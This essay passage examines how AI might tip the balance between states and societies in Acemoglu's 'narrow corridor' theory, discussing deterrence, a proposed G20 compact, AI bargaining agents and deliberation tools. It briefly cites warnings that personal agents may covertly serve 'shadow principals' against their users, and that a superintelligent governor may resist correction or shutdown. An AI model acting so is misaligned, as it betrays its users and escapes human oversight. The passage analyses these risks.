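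Rivalry between countries also weakens the theory's prediction that despotic states end up less capable than free ones because their elites face no rival at home. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states build up their strength to protect themselves from each other because no authority stands above them. A despotic government would then have reason to keep improving its AI even after it had crushed its domestic opponents.

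In Tilly's history, rulers facing foreign rivals needed soldiers and taxes, so they had to give their subjects something in return. That bargain may not survive if, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a country's power comes to depend less on its population and more on its supply of advanced chips. Competition between states would then still favor strong government, but it would no longer give governments a reason to keep their citizens' support. This is a more serious problem for the corridor than the diagram's omission of foreign countries, because it could push many states at once away from the balance between state and society.

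### Could there be a global corridor?

If AI power crosses borders, one response is to apply the corridor to the whole world, but it is hard to say what the state and society would then be. The state might be an international agency with the power to inspect data centres and halt dangerous training. But the people of the world have no common elections, parties or press to restrain it, and many live under governments that stop them organising even at home. An agency without real power would be a Paper Leviathan. By the theory's logic, one that gained real power before there was a global society able to restrain it would become a Despotic Leviathan, with no country outside its reach to shelter dissidents or impose sanctions.

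Member states could take society's role in checking the agency, much as national governments restrain the institutions of the European Union. That check would be real, but it would protect governments, including despotic ones. A dictator who blocked an inspection would count as society restraining the Leviathan. The theory is about whether people live at someone else's mercy, and this arrangement could leave billions of them no freer.

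An agency that relied on superintelligent AI would be even harder to restrain. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers giving such a system a limited governing role above the state. Rost sets six requirements, including that people can hold the system to account and can correct it or shut it down, and finds that the system fails four of them. The underlying problem is that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule are roughly equal in intelligence. People who can't follow a ruler's reasoning can't effectively contest it. By Pettit's definition of liberty, they would be unfree even if the ruler were kind. The Red Queen effect rests on the same assumption, since state and society can stay in balance only if each can roughly keep pace with the other.

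Hendrycks and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no world government. They argue that states are already close to what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country bids for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat is also meant to cover a country about to lose control of its own AI, since that would endanger everyone. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

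Deterrence of this kind might stop one state from dominating the rest, but it does nothing to balance a state against its own society. Two despotic governments could deter each other indefinitely. Deterrence could even do harm at home, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to control AI companies more closely and keep their work secret from the public. Like war in the formal model, the threat of sabotage could plausibly help some states into the corridor and push others out.

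Agreements between states are more modest and fit the theory better, because they leave the balance to be struck inside each country. Burnham has been seeking one since at least September 2026, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported a pitch for Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and committed Britain to pursuing it through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

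- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still only an aim. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it cannot enforce what its members agree. The first guardrail may also be impossible to guarantee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

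Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future, but not every G20 member has such a government. A deal that only strengthened governments' control over AI would help a weak state that can't regulate the companies, but it would give a despotic one another tool. The promises of disclosure and independent checks are more useful for keeping state and society in balance, as the corridor requires, provided the information reaches the public and the experts can publish what they find. Citizens could then use that information to put pressure on both the companies and their own government.

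## Could AI strengthen civil society instead?

Disclosure helps only if citizens can act on what they learn, and acting together has always been hard for them. A government already has offices, a payroll and a chain of command, while ten thousand angry residents have to find each other, agree on what they want and trust each other not to drop out. The optimistic case for AI is that if society's main weakness is the difficulty of organising, a technology that makes organising easier should help society more than the state, which has long been organised.

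Bullock and colleagues make part of this case alongside their warnings. They expect "AI-native" organisations, in which hundreds or thousands of agents coordinate people and software, and think these might outcompete traditional hierarchies. They also think AGI could let people make commitments that others can trust, which would help them organise protests. Suppose 10,000 people would each join a march if all the others did, because the police can't arrest a crowd that size. Nobody wants to go first, so nobody marches. If their agents could collect secret pledges that take effect only when the 10,000th comes in, the march would go ahead.

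### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier, one of that paper's three authors, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute without regulation if bargaining were cheap. In practice it is expensive, so governments impose crude rules instead. Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI advocate that negotiates in a split second, based on its owner's preferences. A delivery truck's agent would pay the people on a street for its fumes or choose another route. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a collective price.

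In a hypothetical example, a factory would gain $300,000 by raising its emissions, which would cost each of 10,000 residents $50, or $500,000 in all. If joining a campaign against the increase takes $100 worth of a person's time, nobody joins, and the factory raises its emissions even though the total harm exceeds its gain. If an AI agent can do the work for $1, joining makes sense. Provided the residents have a right to clean air, they can ask for $500,000 in compensation, which the factory won't pay, so emissions stay where they are.

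If the factory has the right to pollute, however, the residents must pay it at least $300,000 not to. That is still a good deal at $30 each, but only for residents who can afford it. Each resident would also do better to let the neighbours pay, and a loyal agent would notice this, so making negotiation easier doesn't end free-riding. Krier accepts that agents can't make the constitutional choice of who starts with which rights for people, and that a poor farmer who urgently needs cash might sell a right too cheaply. Krier's remedies include public vouchers for agents, and using equal votes instead of prices to decide questions about a community's values.

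Some residents might also hold out for absurd sums. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately states a minimum price, software combines these into one offer, and everyone gets the same price. Members are supposed to do best by stating their true minimums. But if every member has to agree, the common price can't be lower than the highest minimum, so whoever sets that minimum gains by exaggerating a little. Krier also proposes an extra fee that rises with the price a person claims, which would reduce the incentive to exaggerate.

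Ideas similar to Krier's appear in other work. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents that cheaply mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs, but says the results for firms and users will depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only within one.

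That depends partly on whether agents are loyal to their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents for better ones. This seems plausible for shopping, where a customer can compare prices. But users would find it much harder to notice that an agent was slightly slow to join campaigns against the company that made it.

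Privacy is a bigger problem for the corridor. Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that central planners fail because they lack knowledge that people hold only in their heads. Personal agents would turn much of that knowledge into explicit, machine-readable prices. A government that obtained those prices would know things about its citizens that central planners could not. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that pass on preferences without exposing the data behind them, but these would have to protect the data from the state as well as from companies.

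The proposal also needs a capable state. Krier wants a leaner government that still enforces contracts, property rights and criminal law. If the trucking company refuses to pay the agreed fee, a court has to make it pay. Agent bargaining would therefore work best in countries already in the corridor. Under a Paper Leviathan nobody would enforce the deals, and under a Despotic Leviathan the state could ignore them.

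### Taking part in decisions

The best-known experiment concerns a smaller task, helping people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, members criticised the one they liked most, and the model revised it. The experiments had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together after the discussion.

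The 56 to 44 preference for the machine over human mediators is modest, but a machine that only matched them would still matter because it could serve thousands of groups at once. Bullock and colleagues hope that AGI could run deliberations with millions of citizens.

They also point to a working system, Community Notes on the social network X. Users propose notes that correct a post or add context, and the software favours notes that people on different sides of politics find helpful. Anyone can inspect the algorithm. The economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue for tools of this kind in *Plurality* (2024). In 2015 Taiwan used one such tool, Polis, in a consultation on how to regulate Uber. Participants voted on each other's statements, and the software highlighted the ones that appealed to groups who otherwise disagreed.

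Digital twins, models of individual citizens that could vote on their behalf, are less developed. In one study that Bullock and colleagues describe, a twin consisted of little more than a person's demographic details and some choices between pairs of policies. Another found that language models could produce consistent overall results on simple ballots, especially under voting rules that aim for proportional representation. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that is right 99% of the time might be a reasonable proxy for someone without the time or knowledge to take part.

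But 99% accuracy may not be enough in a close vote. Suppose one side has 50.5% support and every voter sends a twin. If the 1% of errors are random, they mostly cancel out. If they all hurt the leading side, it drops to 49.5% and loses. Twins built on the same model could easily err in the same direction.

A deeper limit of all these tools is that they help society work out what it wants but don't make the state act on it. In the corridor theory, society's power includes both abilities. The Habermas Machine study measured what participants thought of the statements, and nobody in power had to act on them. Taiwan's consultation didn't bind its government, and X's owner can change Community Notes at will.

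### Auditing officials

Acemoglu identified the difficulty in a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* Private parties can make a deal because a court will enforce it, but no higher authority can enforce a deal with the state, so rulers can't credibly promise not to misuse their power later. Krier concedes the point but argues that public records of agents' deals would make theft and bribery more obvious, and that automated audits of public spending would make corrupt officials easier to catch.

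Audits with AI would benefit society, since a small newspaper or campaign group could check contracts that only a large team of accountants can check now. But detecting wrongdoing does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of software that flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Even when inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. In that case, the government was looking for people who were cheating it. Officials would presumably be even slower to act on evidence against themselves, unless voters or judges forced them to.

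### Cheap AI for everyone?

Public vouchers for agents would cost little if AI prices keep falling. Krier expects the cost of an agent to approach zero as the technology becomes a commodity, and suggests that legal work that now costs $10,000 might one day cost pennies.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) agree that cheap, "good enough" agents could spread widely, but they distinguish between having an agent, having a good one and having many. A rich organisation can have all three. They cite studies in which stronger agents consistently exploited weaker ones in negotiations, and warn that well-funded groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations.

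This suggests that falling prices help with some tasks much more than others. An agent that explains a benefits letter or fills in an appeal form is useful however good the government's AI is. In a negotiation, a lawsuit or a contest for public attention, success depends on being better than the other side. If a campaign group spends $1,000 on AI and a ministry spends $10 million, a tenfold price cut still leaves the ministry with the tax records and 10,000 times as much AI as the group.

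So a country can leave the corridor even if AI strengthens its society every year. In the earlier example, society starts at 0.5, the state starts at 0.6, and the maximum gap is 0.2. If AI adds 0.05 a year to society and 0.09 to the state, society rises to 0.65 after three years, but the gap reaches 0.22, which is over the maximum. The country would also leave the corridor if society became stronger than the state by more than 0.2.

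Models that anyone can download offer some protection, because a supplier can't withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that many large American companies use open models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best. He asked Acemoglu why, then, we should worry that AI will centralise power. Acemoglu gave roughly a 30% chance that competition will keep the makers of the leading models from dominating, though he stressed that the figure was made up. Even with such competition, much of the profit might go to chipmakers such as Nvidia.

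Open models also have limits as a tool for citizens. Sharp and colleagues point out that running them well takes computing power and expertise that companies have but most voluntary groups lack.

Governments could also restrict access to AI coordination tools. Bullock and colleagues think public safety may justify limits on who can use the most powerful ones, similar to the controls on dangerous biotechnology, because someone could use them to coordinate a coup or trick people into taking part in something harmful. The danger is real, but a state that licenses these tools also decides how strong its opposition can become. The limits would be compatible with the corridor only if an independent court or regulator did the licensing.

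### Fake citizens

Making it easier to organise also makes it easier to fake a movement. If government agents secretly supply 9,000 of the 10,000 conditional pledges needed for a march, it goes ahead with only 1,000 people, and the police can arrest them.

Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could also use swarms of agents to produce personalised propaganda at scale. Most of the covert influence campaigns that OpenAI has reported since 2024 attracted little attention from real people. But OpenAI could only report the campaigns it detected, and more convincing ones would be harder to detect.

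Even honest campaigns could lose influence if AI makes them effortless. In a comment under Krier's essay, a reader points out that effort can be useful because it shows that a person cares, as with job applications, which AI now makes trivial to send in bulk. Similarly, a member of parliament who gets 5,000 handwritten letters learns that 5,000 people each gave up an evening to write. If agents can send 5,000 letters in a second, the letters are very weak evidence that people care, and the member may stop reading them.

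Identity checks could restore some of that value. Bullock and colleagues discuss systems that verify people continuously, and "identity escrow" services that let users reveal only part of who they are. They recognise that such systems could be used for constant surveillance. The requirement is especially strict for a protest movement, which has to prove that its members are real without telling the police their names.

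### Can organisation replace lost leverage?

Even if all of this works, and citizens can organise with almost no effort with people they know to be real, they would still need something to threaten the state with. Even a perfectly organised strike may achieve nothing if AI does most of the work.

Citizens without work can still exert pressure by voting, suing and, as a last resort, revolting. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) describes earlier work with Robinson in which elites extend the vote because people without it can threaten a revolution. Unemployment might even make that threat stronger. In an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu considered what would happen if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs, and said this had led to revolutions wherever it happened before. He added that revolutions are unpredictable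 and that he doesn't know how social media changes them.

AI agents might make a revolt easier to organise, but automated police would make it easier to put down. In Egypt, the outcome depended heavily on the army. In 2011 protesters who had organised partly through social media filled the squares of Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak fell once the army withdrew its support. Two years later the army removed his elected successor. Easier organising had brought people onto the streets but had not given them lasting control over the state. Votes and lawsuits are better for restraining a government day to day, but they work only while it respects elections and courts.

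### Acemoglu's own view of AI

Acemoglu is gloomier than Krier about where AI is heading, but he thinks societies can choose a different direction. In his Nobel lecture, he explains this with a curve that shows how well off two groups, rich and poor, can be at the same time. A change in bargaining power moves a country along the curve, and new technology shifts the curve itself. If companies use AI to automate too much, including work that people do better, the curve can shift inward and leave most workers much worse off. If AI makes workers more productive, the curve can shift outward, and more people can share the gains. The outcome depends on institutions, on who has power, and on what the technology industry believes is worth building.

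Acemoglu's evidence that people can choose how to use technology comes from earlier forms of automation. The lecture attributes 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation's uneven effects across groups of workers. Yet in Conversations with Tyler he says that Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, and so created many new tasks that American companies did not.

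Acemoglu wants "pro-worker AI", which would let nurses or electricians, for example, do more sophisticated work. He would start by changing what technology companies aim for, with public policy in a supporting role, and he doesn't want a regulator to approve each use. His 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, places this in a wider argument that liberal democracy did well when it delivered shared prosperity. In an August interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he said that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% or more of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

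Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disagrees. He argues in Angelo (2026), *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail'*, that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and led to better ones, and that regulation could cause America to lose its lead over China. Acemoglu agrees that automation has brought great benefits, but thinks wages grew after the war largely because other technologies created new tasks at the same time. He also expects less from AI than its promoters do. In June he estimated that it would raise productivity by about 0.55% over ten years, and in July he said he would raise his estimates a little because models had improved faster than he expected.

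A harder question for Acemoglu is who would redirect AI. The Nobel lecture offers a hopeful precedent from the United States, where a few companies such as Standard Oil dominated industry by the end of the nineteenth century and were gaining political power. Reformers then won antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining. In medieval Venice, by contrast, a few families used their wealth to monopolise politics, and the city lost its dynamism. But the American reformers had the support of voters and workers whom the companies needed. If AI removes that need before people redirect it, they may no longer have the power to do so.

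None of this applies the corridor to AI. The 2019 book opens with Harari's digital dictatorships as one possible future, but the Nobel lecture analyses AI with the curve, and in the 2026 interviews Acemoglu talks mainly about jobs, inequality and corporate power. The lecture comes closest when it suggests that AI may be a "critical juncture", a disruption that magnifies small differences between countries' institutions, and cites *The Narrow Corridor* on how the same shock can have opposite effects. Hammond and Bullock and colleagues went further by asking how much AI adds to the state and how much to society.

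Krier's AI agents could help citizens act together, but they wouldn't keep employers and governments dependent on citizens' work. Acemoglu's pro-worker AI would, if it worked, help maintain the corridor's balance of power by preserving that dependence, so workers could still put pressure on employers and governments by striking.
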